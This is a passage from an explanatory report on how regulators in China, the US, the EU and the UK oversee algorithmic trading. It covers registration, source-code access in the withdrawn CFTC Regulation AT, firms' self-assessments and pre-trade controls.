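SEBI first planned to start the rules on 1 August 2025, then moved the date to 1 October after brokers and vendors objected. SEBI (2025) extended the timetable again on 30 September. The final stage, covering all brokers, came on 1 April 2026.

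### China's reports on programme trading

China's rules start from the account instead of the program. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) released them in May 2024, and they took effect on 8 October that year. According to the legal publisher Conventus Law, the CSRC said it was concerned that fast traders have advantages over small investors and that similar strategies can amplify price swings. The Shanghai Stock Exchange announced the detailed rules in *SSE Issues Self-regulatory Rules to Promote Comprehensive Program Trading Oversight* (2025), and they have applied since 7 July 2025.

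Simmons & Simmons' *China's New Regulations on Programme Trading* explains that investors in China must report their account, the capital and borrowing behind it, their strategies and their software before they start programme trading. They then have five trading days to report a material change in any of these. A trader in China can therefore change strategy before reporting it, whereas in India a black box with new logic must be registered with the exchange again.

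An account counts as high-frequency if it sends more than 300 orders and cancellations in one second, or more than 20,000 in one day. Its owner must also report its maximum order rate and daily order count, and the exchange may watch the account more closely.

The daily threshold covers far slower trading than the one-second threshold does. Chinese share markets are open for four hours a day, so 20,000 messages a day average about 1.4 a second. The EU's threshold is an average of two messages a second in one instrument or four across a whole exchange, counting only liquid instruments, according to ESMA's *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021).

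Separate rules cover futures, with a reporting deadline of 9 April 2026. They define high-frequency trading without numbers, but in practice the market uses a test of 20 or more orders in one second, at least 20 times in a day, according to the legal directory Chambers. Brokers must refuse to open new positions for clients who fail to report, and exchanges must verify what traders declare, including their strategy type and top order rate. Exchanges can check order rates against their own records, but strategy types are harder to verify because they describe what the trader is trying to do.

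If a burst of orders hits the Shanghai exchange, the reports quickly identify the account, its funding and its declared strategies. If several programs trade through that account, someone still has to ask the owner which one was responsible.

### What the identifiers have revealed

Authorities have published very little about what identifiers helped them detect. The most direct official statement came in 2014, shortly after German flagging began. Karsten Hiestermann of Hesse's exchange supervisor told a London conference that his office had underestimated the difficulties and that the quality of surveillance had suffered, according to Markets Media's *German Regulator Warns on Algo Tagging*. Between 90 and 95 percent of orders carried a flag, and the surveillance team had bought new technology to analyse them. Hiestermann thought it too early to quantify any findings, but he said the data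 put the team in a position to ask questions.

Most other figures measure how common algorithmic trading is. ESMA's 2021 review gathered data for 2018 and 2019 from 52 trading venues in 24 countries and found that high-frequency trading made up around 60 percent of share volume. The review was not designed to count cases of abuse.

An earlier ESMA study shows why labels on whole firms are a poor substitute for labels on orders. It covered 100 shares in nine countries in May 2013, before any of these codes existed. ESMA measured high-frequency trading both by counting firms known for it and by how orders behaved, such as how long they lasted before cancellation. The results differed widely, and one method put the share as high as 76 percent of orders, as WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders* reported. A large bank with one very fast desk is easy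 to miss when the label applies to the whole bank.

China's CSRC counted just over 1,600 high-frequency accounts at the end of June 2024, down more than 20 percent since January, according to Caixin Global (2024). The fall came before the new rules took effect. Traders may have left the market or slowed down to stay below the threshold, but it is unclear from the count alone which they did.

Eight years after the codes became compulsory, ESMA warned in a 2026 briefing that European supervisors still have difficulty identifying which strategy caused disorderly or abusive trading when a firm runs several algorithms at once. ESMA attributed this to the lack of a common definition of a strategy.

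## Why did the United States drop its plan to register algorithmic traders and inspect source code?

European supervisors can demand almost any record about a firm's algorithms, and Germany's can prohibit a strategy. The United States came close to a similar system for its futures markets. From 2013 the CFTC worked on Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), which would have required some trading firms to register for the first time and opened their source code (the human-readable instructions that programmers write) to inspection. The CFTC withdrew the plan in 2020. The source code rule had led both traders and the software industry to oppose it, and after the 2016 election the plan's chief critic took over the agency.

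### From a unanimous vote to a split one

In 2013 the CFTC consulted the public on which safeguards automated trading needed. The commissioners voted unanimously in November 2015 to publish a full proposal. The CFTC received 54 letters about it, held a public roundtable in June 2016 and then received 19 more. In November 2016 it issued a supplement that rewrote the most disputed parts and kept the rest.

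The supplement passed by two votes to one, according to FIA (2016). J. Christopher Giancarlo, a Republican commissioner, explained his vote against it in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016). Four days after the vote, Donald Trump won the presidential election. Giancarlo became acting chairman in January 2017, and the CFTC did not advance the plan under him. His successor, Heath Tarbert, called a vote in June 2020, and the commissioners withdrew the plan by three votes to two, with the Republicans in favour and the Democrats against.

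An agency can drop a proposal by not acting on it. Rostin Behnam, one of the two dissenters, called a separate vote to withdraw a proposal highly unusual, especially when the commissioners had issued it unanimously. But the vote let the majority reject the proposal's ideas as well as its text. In its withdrawal notice, the CFTC also decided not to pursue any proposal that would register additional classes of trader or compel firms to hand over source code without a subpoena. A later commission could reverse that decision, but it would have to start the process again.

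### Which firms would have had to register

Under the 2015 proposal, a firm would have had to register if it traded only its own money, used algorithms, and sent orders to an exchange without routing them through a clearing firm. Firms already registered with the CFTC, such as brokers and fund managers, would have been subject to the same rules if they traded by algorithm. The CFTC expected the rules to cover about 420 firms, around 100 of them newly registered.

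Trade groups expected the rule to cover thousands of firms, mainly because of the routing test. Many traders send orders through software that a vendor runs, with limits that the clearing firm sets. CME Group, which operates the largest US futures exchanges, warned that the rule would cover thousands of firms if those orders counted as bypassing the clearing firm. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, calculated that the rules would cover at least 1,270 registered fund managers and advisers if only half of them used an algorithm to execute trades.

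The 2016 supplement added a size test, so the rules would have covered only firms that traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day over a half-year, counting all products on all US futures exchanges. The CFTC applied this test to trading records from the first half of 2016 and found that about 120 firms met it. FIA reported that 70 of them were already registered and 50 were not. A newly covered firm would have had 30 days after the half-year ended to register and 90 days to comply. It could have left the regime after two consecutive half-years below the threshold.

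Firms could easily calculate the figure, and the CFTC could check it against its own data. But the test measured size rather than risk. It counted a corn contract, worth less than $20,000 at the time, the same as an E-mini contract worth over $100,000. Participants at the roundtable objected that a small firm's faulty program can also disrupt a market, and that firms would adjust their trading to stay under any threshold.

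The CFTC answered the second objection by adding together the volumes of companies under common control and by banning the use of several companies to evade the threshold. But a group over the threshold would have had to register only enough companies to bring its unregistered volume below 20,000 contracts a day. A group with one company trading 15,000 contracts a day and another trading 8,000 could therefore have registered only the smaller one.

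The CFTC needed a category that already existed in law, so it would have classed the new registrants as "floor traders", the closest fit, although most of them had never worked on a trading floor. At the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Agriculture's *Examining the CFTC's Proposed Rule* (2016), chairman K. Michael Conaway recalled that Congress had required floor traders to register some 25 years earlier to keep people with felony convictions out of the trading pits. CME Group doubted that the CFTC could extend the category to cover computers without a new statute.

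### Tests, controls and yearly reports

A covered firm would have had to test every algorithm, and every change to one, before using it. The tests would have had to be reasonably designed to reveal circumstances that might later cause a disruption. Like RTS 6, the plan listed no test scenarios and set no pass mark. The supplement eased most of the other duties.

| Duty | 2015 proposal | 2016 supplement |
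|---|---|---|
| Who runs pre-trade controls | Trading firm, clearing firm and exchange | Trading firm or its broker, plus the exchange |
| Which orders the controls cover | Algorithmic orders of covered firms | All electronic orders |
| Where firms test | In-house and on each exchange they use | Wherever the firm chooses |
| What firms send each year | Reports to the exchanges on their controls | A certification by the chief executive or chief compliance officer |
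| Who may see source code | CFTC staff, on request | CFTC staff, after a vote of the commissioners |

The yearly reports had drawn heavy criticism. Andrew Vrabel, who ran investigations at CME Group, told the House Committee on Agriculture that the reports would be out of date by the time an exchange could read them, and that only the people who had built an algorithm could judge it properly. Richard Gorelick, head of the Texas trading firm RGM Advisors, said that a firm trading hundreds of products may change its risk limits several times a day. The clearing firm and the exchange often see those changes as they happen, so they would learn little from a yearly list.

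Replacing the reports with a certification reduced the paperwork, but exchanges would still have had to review firms' controls and correct inadequate settings. Giancarlo pointed out that the exchanges said they lacked the technical ability to do this.

Gorelick also found that the 2015 text gave firms a reason to write less down. It treated certain departures from a firm's own written policies as violations of the rule, so a firm with detailed policies risked more penalties than a firm with vague ones. The CFTC said in the supplement that it was considering a narrower definition.

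### How source code moved out of routine inspection

The 2015 proposal required each covered firm to keep a repository of its source code, with a record of who made each material change, when and why. It treated the code as an ordinary business record, which any representative of the CFTC or the Department of Justice may inspect without a subpoena. The CFTC later said that it had never meant to collect every firm's code in one place, and that some commenters had misread the proposal.

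The supplement proposed a separate rule for source code. Firms would have had to keep three sets of records for five years: the code itself, including settings and formulas; any records of material changes; and any log files, which show what a system did from moment to moment. They would not have had to create records they did not otherwise make.

The point about log files came from the roundtable, where a participant from the trading firm KCG described how engineers investigate a strange trade. They first check the logs to see whether the incoming data, the algorithm or a control failed, and they might ask a developer to walk them through the code only after that. With source code alone, CFTC staff would have lacked the context that the firm's own engineers rely on.

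Enforcement staff who suspected a violation could obtain these records by subpoena. Market oversight staff who wanted to understand an unusual event could use a "special call", a demand that they already sent to traders on their own authority. For source code, the commissioners would have to vote to approve each special call. Timothy Massad, the chairman, described this requirement as a significant departure from normal practice.

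### Did the subpoena matter?

Giancarlo accepted that the CFTC could already obtain source code by subpoena, but he objected that a special call took away the owner's chance to contest the demand. He argued that the special call would not be faster, since both routes needed a vote of the commissioners.

Suppose wheat futures fall 6 percent in two minutes and then recover, and one firm's program sold the whole way down. Nobody suspects an offence, but CFTC staff want to know why the program did not stop. Under the supplement, they would ask the commissioners to approve a special call. If the commissioners voted for it, the firm would have to produce the code promptly at its own expense, and refusing would break a CFTC rule. If the agency used a subpoena instead, the firm could refuse until the agency went to court, where a judge would decide whether the demand was within the agency's powers.

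Giancarlo was right about speed, and his point weakens the CFTC's case. If a subpoena was easy to get, the special call gave the agency little beyond the power to ask for source code without an open investigation, yet the CFTC put the whole plan at risk for that power.

Firms stood to lose only limited court protection if the CFTC could demand source code by special call instead of subpoena. *Opening Statement of Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo before the CFTC Staff Roundtable* (2016) explains that the agency is entitled to information "reasonably relevant" to an inquiry within its purview, a loose test that few demands fail. The special call may also have had the stricter voting requirement. Under the CFTC's investigation rules, one vote can authorise staff to issue subpoenas throughout an investigation, whereas the supplement required the commissioners to approve each special call.

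Giancarlo's other complaint, which was harder to answer, was that the supplement did not stop oversight staff from passing code to enforcement staff, who would then not need a subpoena. The CFTC could have restricted such sharing in the rule.

### Theft, foreign governments and vendors' code

Opponents also doubted that the government could keep the code safe. Hackers had taken 21.5 million records from the US government's personnel office, and a 2012 breach at the CFTC had put employees' social security numbers at risk. Massad replied that the agency had obtained source code before and protected it. Only the supplement's explanatory text suggested precautions, such as reading code at the firm's offices or on a computer with no network connection. Giancarlo wanted them in the rule, along with a duty to return the code afterwards.

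Eight trade associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce and several software groups, warned in a joint letter that other governments would copy the rule. The United States had recently opposed a Chinese plan to make technology companies submit source code before selling equipment to banks. The Chinese plan set a condition for selling a product, while the US rule was part of supervising a firm's conduct in a market, but a government looking for an excuse to demand source code might ignore that difference.

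Many trading firms license their algorithms from vendors and never see the code, which created a practical problem. Trading Technologies, a large software supplier, said at the roundtable that it did not give its customers access to its code. The supplement would have let a trading firm meet the testing rules with a certification from the vendor, provided the firm checked its accuracy and obtained a new one after each material change. But the firm would still have been responsible for producing the code if the CFTC called for it, so it could have broken the rule because its vendor refused to share the code. European firms face a similar difficulty, which ESMA wants them to settle in their vendor contracts.

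Even with access to source code, the CFTC might have learned little. Gorelick's firm had about 100 employees and over a million lines of code in about ten programming languages, and it changed some of that code almost daily. Gorelick thought that reading the code would not help the CFTC predict how a system would behave among other traders, and that records of orders and cancellations would be cheaper and more useful. He thought parts of the code could be useful in abuse cases as evidence of a trader's intent.

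Tarbert added another objection in 2020. He argued that the plan's list of controls, which dated from 2015, would have stayed the same while trading changed. Since 2015, futures volumes had grown by over 50 percent and markets had gone through record volatility. This argument is weaker than the others because the plan named broad types of control, such as limits on order size, price and message rates, and left the settings to firms. RTS 6 names similar types, and European supervisors still use them.

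### What the defenders wanted to keep

Collin Peterson, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Agriculture, said that 15 to 30 disruptions similar to the flash crash had occurred every year since 2010, in markets from US government bonds to crude oil. He did not say how many of them algorithms had caused. Gorelick cited SEC research that attributed most such events to human mistakes, such as mistyped orders. Peterson's figure is therefore a better argument for automatic checks on every order than for registering algorithmic traders.

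Behnam pointed to a more recent case, in September and October 2019, when messages in Eurodollar futures (contracts on short-term dollar interest rates) reportedly rose tenfold. The exchange increased its penalties for excessive messages and cut off repeat offenders. Behnam argued that a CFTC rule requiring message limits could well have prevented the episode. A supporter of the withdrawal could answer that the exchange solved the problem without such a rule.

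Massad defended the source code rule as fair. The CFTC had for years reviewed the records of people who traded by hand, and he saw no reason for "those who use machines" to escape the same scrutiny. He denied that the CFTC would be seizing property, since a firm could keep trading while staff reviewed its code. Giancarlo answered that a trader's old records show past trades, whereas source code sets out a firm's future strategy. Both descriptions are accurate, so treating code as an ordinary business record did not settle the dispute.

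Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, considered the source code provisions the most important in the plan. It said that without them, regulators would have to reconstruct a manipulative algorithm from market data alone, which it called impossible.

By late 2016 the CFTC and the industry agreed on several parts of the plan. The futures industry had proposed that every electronic order pass through pre-trade controls, and the CFTC had adopted the idea. The Managed Funds Association and Gorelick supported a duty to preserve source code. The two sides disagreed mostly about registration, access to source code without a subpoena, and how detailed the rules should be. The FIA had asked the CFTC to split the plan into separate rules for controls, for development and testing, and for registration. Had the CFTC done so, it might have secured the controls before the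 change of government. Instead, the 2020 withdrawal dropped the agreed parts along with the disputed ones. Dan Berkovitz, the other dissenter, conceded that some elements "may have been a bridge too far" but thought the rest deserved another look.

### Three principles for exchanges

At the same time as it withdrew Regulation AT, the CFTC proposed three Risk Principles for electronic trading. They apply to exchanges rather than trading firms:

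1. An exchange must have rules for its market participants to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions and system anomalies linked to electronic trading.
2. It must subject all electronic orders to pre-trade controls with the same aim.
3. It must promptly notify the CFTC of significant disruptions and provide information about the causes and the remedy.

An exchange complies if its rules and controls are "reasonably designed" for these purposes, and the CFTC judges this by an objective standard. Tarbert argued that such a standard, unlike a list of controls, would not go out of date.

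Behnam objected that the principles required nothing new. In its own cost analysis, the CFTC had said that exchanges' existing practices might already comply, and he asked whether the exercise was "anything more than creating a box to check". Brian Quintenz, who voted for the principles, agreed that all exchanges already had such controls, but he welcomed a rule that merely codified what they did. Behnam also thought the wording was so vague that a future commission could read almost anything into it, for instance if it wanted to punish someone after a crash.

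The CFTC adopted the principles in December 2020, largely as proposed. They require exchanges to report disruptions to the agency, which can enforce that duty. The agency does not learn from them which firms trade by algorithm, how those firms test their programs or whether they keep old versions of their code. Behnam led the CFTC from 2021 to early 2025, and it did not revive Regulation AT. In December 2024 its staff issued an advisory on artificial intelligence that reminded firms and exchanges that existing rules still applied and added no new ones.

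### What regulators of share trading adopted instead

The SEC had taken a simpler approach in its Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010. The rule applies to brokers that can send orders directly to a stock exchange or similar venue, whether for themselves or for clients. They must have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, orders with an obviously wrong price or size, and apparent duplicates. Brokers must generally keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, so clients cannot loosen them.

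The broker must also keep a written description of the controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year. Each year its chief executive, or an equivalent officer, must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. The broker keeps these documents and shows them to examiners, but does not send the SEC annual reports. A broker may use outside technology if it does due diligence on it. The SEC has brought cases under the rule, including one against the trading firm Knight Capital.

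This rule avoided the disputes that defeated Regulation AT. Brokers were already registered with the SEC, so the rule needed no new registration category or threshold. The controls apply to every order, so nobody had to define a trading algorithm. The SEC asked for a description of the controls instead of the trading code, so firms did not have to defend trade secrets. However, the SEC learns almost nothing from the rule about the algorithms themselves.

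The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers, registers people instead. Since January 2017, employees of its member firms must pass an exam and register as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy for shares, or if they supervise that work day to day. A junior programmer working under a registered lead developer does not have to register. The exam tests whether developers know the trading rules, and registration gives FINRA a named person to question and discipline, but neither shows whether a particular algorithm is safe.

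Some fast trading firms avoided this duty because they belonged to an exchange but not to FINRA. In 2023 the SEC narrowed the exemption that had allowed this. These firms were already registered with the SEC as brokers, so it could make the change without a dispute over who counts as an algorithmic trader.

Like Regulation AT, a broader SEC plan never took effect. In July 2023 the agency proposed rules on "predictive data analytics" for brokers and investment advisers whose software steers customers, such as an app that nudges people to trade more often because the firm earns money from each trade. Firms would have had to test the technology before use and periodically afterwards, document the results, and eliminate or neutralise any conflict that put the firm's interests ahead of the customer's. The proposal covered almost any computational method that predicts or guides investment behaviour,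 which critics said could include an ordinary spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025, along with 13 other proposals.

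## What did supervisors learn from firms' filings and self-assessments?

Under Regulation AT, the CFTC would have received yearly certifications from trading firms and could have demanded their source code. Supervisors in the EU and the UK have had wider powers since January 2018. They receive a notification from each firm that trades by algorithm, and they can request its self-assessment, test records and descriptions of its strategies. But by late 2020, most of the EU's national authorities had rarely requested this information.

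Four inquiries show what supervisors found when they did look. The FCA's *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* (2018) describes reviews the FCA carried out shortly before MiFID II took effect. ESMA's *MiFID II consultation paper on algorithmic trading* (December 2020) reports national authorities' answers to a questionnaire, and a final report followed in September 2021. In 2024, authorities across the EU jointly examined pre-trade controls, and in 2025 the FCA published its review of principal trading firms, which trade with their own money.

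| Inquiry | Who answered | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FCA, 2018 | Firms such as banks, investment managers and principal traders (the FCA gave no number) | Interviews with traders, developers, control staff and senior managers |
| ESMA, 2020–2021 | National authorities, then firms and exchanges in a public consultation | Counts of notifications, accounts of supervisors' practice, opinions on the rules |
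| EU-wide action, 2024 | Firms that trade by algorithm, through their national authorities | Answers on how firms set, monitor and govern pre-trade controls |
| FCA, 2025 | Ten principal trading firms of different sizes | Latest self-assessments and validation reports, then a data request and meetings |

ESMA's briefing of February 2026 contains guidance for supervisors and draws on the 2024 action.

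### Counting the notifications

ESMA collected figures from authorities in 18 countries. Firms had sent 246 notifications to their home authorities, a third of them in Germany, and 911 to the authorities of the exchanges where they traded.

Some countries depend heavily on other countries' supervisors. Belgium's authority had 58 notifications from firms trading by algorithm on Belgian exchanges, but only two from firms for which it was the home authority. To learn about the other firms' programs, it normally has to ask their home authorities. The national authorities reported no problems with such requests, though ESMA noted that they seemed to have very little contact with each other.

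Notifications were less useful for finding firms that had failed to notify as required. On the largest exchanges, between 42 and 60 percent of members had typically notified, while on some regional exchanges fewer than 10 percent had. A low figure could mean that few members use algorithms or that many ignored the duty, and supervisors can't tell which from the count alone. ESMA cautioned that the totals might not fully reflect the number of firms involved. Very few exchange members without the investment industry's usual licences, such as insurers and pension funds, had notified, although the duty covers them too.

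Most authorities had no formal rules on what a notification should contain. A couple advised firms to include the number of algorithms they used, a short description of each and an account of how the algorithms depended on one another. In 2021 ESMA proposed a common form with 18 fields for similar information. Most respondents welcomed it, saying it added no new duties. Making it compulsory would have required a change to RTS 6, so ESMA encouraged firms to use it voluntarily in the meantime.

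Supervisors also knew little about clients who traded through another firm's access to an exchange. Home authorities had 87 notifications from firms that offered such access, but the law did not require these firms to report how many clients used it. In its consultation, ESMA suggested a yearly list of client names. Most respondents objected, pointing out that the clients' codes already appeared in transaction reports.

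### Who read the self-assessments

According to ESMA, only a limited number of authorities used their Article 17 power to demand details from firms. They did so mostly during periodic inspections, and a handful asked regularly outside inspections. A minority requested the yearly self-assessments. Some authorities had very few firms to ask, since algorithmic trading firms cluster in a few countries. Estonia's authority, for example, had one notification from a home firm, and Malta's had three.

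The national authorities told ESMA that RTS 6 generally worked well and they saw no urgent problems with it. Most of them did not request the self-assessments, so this opinion probably rested on inspections and the absence of serious trouble in their markets.

The authorities that did read the documents found them useful but hard to compare, because firms could write them in any form. Suppose the Amsterdam firm sends 60 pages with test results for each of its 201 algorithms, and a competitor sends four pages stating that it tests all of its algorithms. The competitor may test just as thoroughly, but the Dutch authority cannot tell from the documents whether it does.

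Exchanges must also assess themselves, and most told ESMA that the exercise had changed nothing. A handful reported that they had found weaknesses in their systems or governance, fixed low-level risks or improved their documents, and the changes included a new trading system. National authorities thought the assessments resembled statements of compliance more than proper examinations of systems and controls. Both accounts can be true, since an exchange may find a fault while preparing its assessment and still send the supervisor a bland document.

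### The dispute over a common format

In December 2020 ESMA proposed a standard EU format for firms' self-assessments. Firms would also have had to send each assessment to their authority and state which test environment they had used for which algorithms. ESMA expected this to mean more work, so it offered to require the assessment every two years instead of every year.

A slight majority of respondents opposed the format. They argued that firms already had a process for the yearly assessment, that nobody had shown the existing documents to be inadequate, and that one form would not suit firms of very different size and complexity. In ICMA's *Reply form for the Consultation Paper*, a taskforce of the International Capital Market Association, a bond-market trade body, rejected "excessively prescribed" formats but accepted that firms should hand over their assessments promptly when an authority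 asked. Supporters of the format thought it would give firms more legal certainty, and some pointed out that templates were already in use.

The opponents had a point about the evidence. The authorities complained that the documents were hard to compare, which does not prove that firms had assessed themselves badly. But few authorities had read the documents, so few could have produced evidence of poor self-assessment. The opponents themselves stressed that regulators should evaluate the assessments.

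Most respondents to the same consultation had accepted a standard form for notifications, which cover facts such as names, exchanges and numbers of algorithms. In a self-assessment, a firm has to judge its own faults, and a standard layout makes it easier for a supervisor to see which firm has admitted least. That may explain part of the resistance to a standard self-assessment form, although respondents did not give this reason.

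ESMA dropped the format in its 2021 report, conceding that a single template would be too prescriptive. It still recommended the two-year cycle and a duty to submit every assessment, although most respondents had opposed its wider set of changes. Neither recommendation had become law by 2026.

ESMA gave up on a binding form, but it revived part of the idea in its February 2026 briefing by asking for an article-by-article self-assessment. The briefing is advice, which firms may ignore without explaining why.

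Fixed headings would make omissions easy to spot, because a firm with nothing to say about outsourcing would have to leave a visible gap. They would do less to show whether the answers are true or well supported. A firm could write "compliant" under every article, much like the statements of compliance that authorities had complained about. ESMA tries to prevent this by asking for a clear rationale, but sets no standard for the evidence behind it.

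ESMA also explained in the briefing that firms are not required to meet the criteria in an annex to RTS 6, which help them judge how large and complex their business is. This clarification suggests that some firms had been assessing their compliance against the wrong list.

### What improved in Britain between 2018 and 2025

The FCA relied much less on documents in its first reviews. Its staff followed algorithms from development through testing to release, and interviewed the people who built, used and checked them. They found that firms had taken steps to reduce the risks, but some had no suitable process for identifying all their algorithmic trading. Firms that made only a basic search found the algorithms on well-established desks but often missed those in areas that used them less.

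Firms also had trouble showing what they counted as a material change. They often documented their decisions so poorly that they struggled to prove their approval procedures were sound. Some lacked a clear inventory of their algorithms and could describe them only in general terms.

By 2025, firms' inventories of their algorithms had improved. Most of the ten firms that the FCA reviewed kept complete inventories. Many of these described each algorithm's purpose, named its owner and approved operators, and listed the markets where it traded. Some inventories still left out who could operate an algorithm.

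Most firms had a clear and consistent definition of a material change. Some looked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor, and some required a senior manager to approve every change regardless of size. Both practices counter the incentive to call a change minor.

Conformance testing was mostly sound as well. Most firms ran the tests the exchange required, and some ran many more. Firms with poorly defined procedures sometimes kept poor records too. All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. Many placed them on an internal server so that orders breaking a limit could not leave the firm.

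The FCA concluded that self-assessments had improved since 2018, but the two reviews are hard to compare directly. The 2018 review covered banks and investment managers as well as specialist traders, and the FCA found that senior managers at non-specialist firms sometimes knew too little about their own algorithms. The ten firms reviewed in 2025 were all specialists, so they might have done better even if nothing had changed. The duty to write a self-assessment under RTS 6 also began only in January 2018, after the FCA had made its earlier observations. Ten firms are too few to establish how common each fault is across the sector, and the FCA used terms such as "some" and "most" without giving counts.

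### What stayed weak

Some of the ten firms' self-assessments omitted parts of RTS 6, such as IT outsourcing or compliance staff training. Others referred to outdated policies or described processes unclearly. Some firms had identified deficiencies but needed to fix them more efficiently.

The weakness that changed least was in compliance departments. In 2018, most of the smaller specialist firms involved compliance staff throughout development, but those staff did not necessarily know enough to ask the right questions. At larger firms, compliance staff were not always fully involved. Seven years later, compliance staff at some firms questioned developers closely about how an algorithm would behave in the market, while those at others lacked the technical knowledge to challenge developers effectively. Firms need to hire or train people to fix this, whereas they can fix a missing definition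 or an incomplete inventory by writing one.

Stress testing also varied. Some firms invented scenarios, some replayed turbulent days from the past, and some did both. The better firms quickly added new periods of market stress to their test data. Other firms' tests lacked sophistication or seemed to cover only a narrow range of conditions, and some firms ran tests without written procedures.

Some firms focused on whether the algorithm worked and considered the risk of market abuse more thoroughly in post-trade surveillance. If an algorithm had drifted into a pattern resembling spoofing, such a firm would probably have discovered it only after the orders had reached the market.

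Firms that used algorithms from outside suppliers relied on the suppliers' simulation tests, and in some cases lacked a good technical understanding of how the algorithms were developed. Such a firm's self-assessment partly repeats what the supplier told it, so a supervisor reading it is two steps removed from the tests.

Every firm received individual feedback. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, reports that the FCA had used attestations with two firms. In an attestation, a senior person formally confirms that the firm has taken, or will take, the steps the regulator wants. The FCA had made no further data requests since completing the review, but the reply dates from September 2025, only weeks after the FCA published its findings, so it is little evidence of the long-term follow-up. Still, an attestation is again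 the firm's own word, and without later checks the FCA cannot know whether the two firms took those steps.

### Pre-trade controls across the EU

After a flash crash in the Nordic countries in May 2022, ESMA and the national authorities sent questionnaires to a sample of investment firms, then launched an EU-wide joint examination in January 2024 (ESMA, 2024).

Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA and NCAs to coordinate supervisory activities on MiFID II pre-trade controls* (2024) lists its four subjects:

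- how firms design their pre-trade controls and choose the limits, including hard and soft blocks
- how these controls work together with a firm's credit and risk limits
- who monitors and governs the controls
- what happens when a firm outsources its trading to a country outside the EU

ESMA reported the results of its common supervisory action on pre-trade controls in July 2025. Most firms had built these controls into their trading and risk management, but their practices were "often divergent and not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025). The announcement did not include the number of firms that fell short.

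Finland's Financial Supervisory Authority published more about its part of the action in *Thematic assessment on pre-trade controls implemented by investment service providers* (2025), which covered Finnish firms that had notified it of their algorithmic trading. The firms' replies indicated that they generally had the required controls. However, some firms reported that their compliance department had no apparent role in these controls, and at one firm even risk management took no part in governing or monitoring them. The people responsible for day-to-day operations handled the alerts on their own.

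That answer is surprisingly frank, because RTS 6 requires someone independent of the traders to monitor algorithmic trading. The authority got it by asking specifically who did what. But it chose its sample from the list of notifications, so it could not find firms that traded by algorithm without ever having notified.

The British reviews support the same conclusion as the EU action. In 2018 every firm the FCA reviewed had controls in the main areas that RTS 6 covers, but some controls were much cruder than others. One firm might cap its messages per day, and another per 15 minutes. In a hypothetical case where a faulty program sends 5,000 messages a minute, a daily cap of one million would stop it after more than three hours, while a cap of 50,000 per 15 minutes would stop it after ten minutes. Some firms also applied the same limits to many clients or strategies, often at levels far above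 normal trading.

If supervisors had only asked "Do you limit your messages?" on a form, both firms would have answered yes. Nearly every firm in all of these reviews had the controls, so supervisors had to ask about the settings, the reasons for them and who was in charge of them to find differences between firms.

ESMA (2026) explained that its new briefing focuses on areas where supervisors' practices had also diverged, including pre-trade controls, testing and outsourcing. Two firms with identical arrangements could therefore have faced different expectations in different countries. The briefing came almost four years after the Nordic crash.

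### What supervisors could learn only by asking further

Supervisors can use notifications to decide which firms to question, as Finland's authority did. Self-assessments are more informative because a reader can compare them with RTS 6 to see which subjects a firm has left out and whether its policies are out of date. In 2025 the FCA began by reviewing firms' self-assessments, checking whether each covered every part of RTS 6, how good it was and what evidence supported its conclusions. It then chose areas to examine more closely through a data request and meetings.

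The FCA did not record which stage of its reviews produced each finding. Reviewers can see missing subjects and outdated policies in the documents. It is much harder to compare a compliance officer's knowledge with a developer's from a report that both departments helped write. The FCA's 2018 findings on that comparison came from reviews in which its staff had met the people concerned.

Reading the documents first was still useful, because a supervisor with little time can skip the subjects a firm has covered well and use the meetings to ask about the gaps. But a firm with polished documents may then receive fewer questions than it should. The FCA found that larger firms generally had the most comprehensive self-assessments, which may reflect larger staffs as well as better controls.

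Some firms had outside auditors review their self-assessments, which often produced recommendations and a list of actions that the firm tracked. An auditor can catch mistakes before the supervisor sees the document, although the firm chooses and pays the auditor.

### The case that the rules worked

ESMA concluded in 2021 that no fundamental issues had emerged with the EU's algorithmic trading regime and that it had "overall delivered on its objectives", according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *ESMA publishes MiFID II review report on algorithmic trading* (2021). The vast majority of respondents to the consultation also assessed the regime positively. Many noted that European markets kept working when prices swung violently at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in early 2020. Some added that algorithmic trading firms had caused no major problems during that period.

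This tested the rules under volatility comparable to that of the 2008 financial crisis, and the result counts in their favour. Most respondents still wanted better environments for testing their algorithms. Many were subject to the rules and had reason to prefer a familiar regime to a stricter one. Several explicitly asked for no changes without a robust study of costs and benefits.

It is also unclear which rules deserve the credit. The exchanges' circuit breakers tripped around 2,400 times in the second week of March 2020 and 4,000 in the third, according to ESMA, against a long-run average of about 150 a week. These halts clearly did much to contain the trouble. Firms' tests and limits may have prevented more, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the halts using market-wide data. The Nordic flash crash came seven months after ESMA's favourable report.

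### What no review measured

None of the inquiries tested whether firms with better self-assessments had fewer failures, and the published findings do not compare what firms wrote about their algorithms with what those algorithms later did in the market. The inquiries also did not estimate how many firms had failed to notify or what the yearly assessments cost to produce.

A supervisor could check whether firms with better self-assessments have fewer failures by grading the self-assessments for one year and then counting each firm's erroneous orders, cancelled trades and interventions by exchanges in the next. It would have to allow for size, because a firm that sends a hundred times as many orders has more opportunities for error and, judging by the FCA's findings, probably also a longer self-assessment. Serious failures are rare, so a sample of ten firms would be far too small. An EU-wide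 comparison would need firms to submit every assessment, as ESMA recommended in 2021, and authorities to grade them all in the same way.

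## Did the testing and documentation prevent trading failures?

Without a study linking self-assessments to later failures, the most detailed evidence comes from enforcement cases, in which investigators compared a firm's documents with what its systems did. Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million in August 2012 because of a software fault. In May 2022, Citigroup's London business sent a mistaken order into markets across Europe. Both firms were already subject to rules on trading controls and had reviewed their controls.

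### Why prevented failures go uncounted

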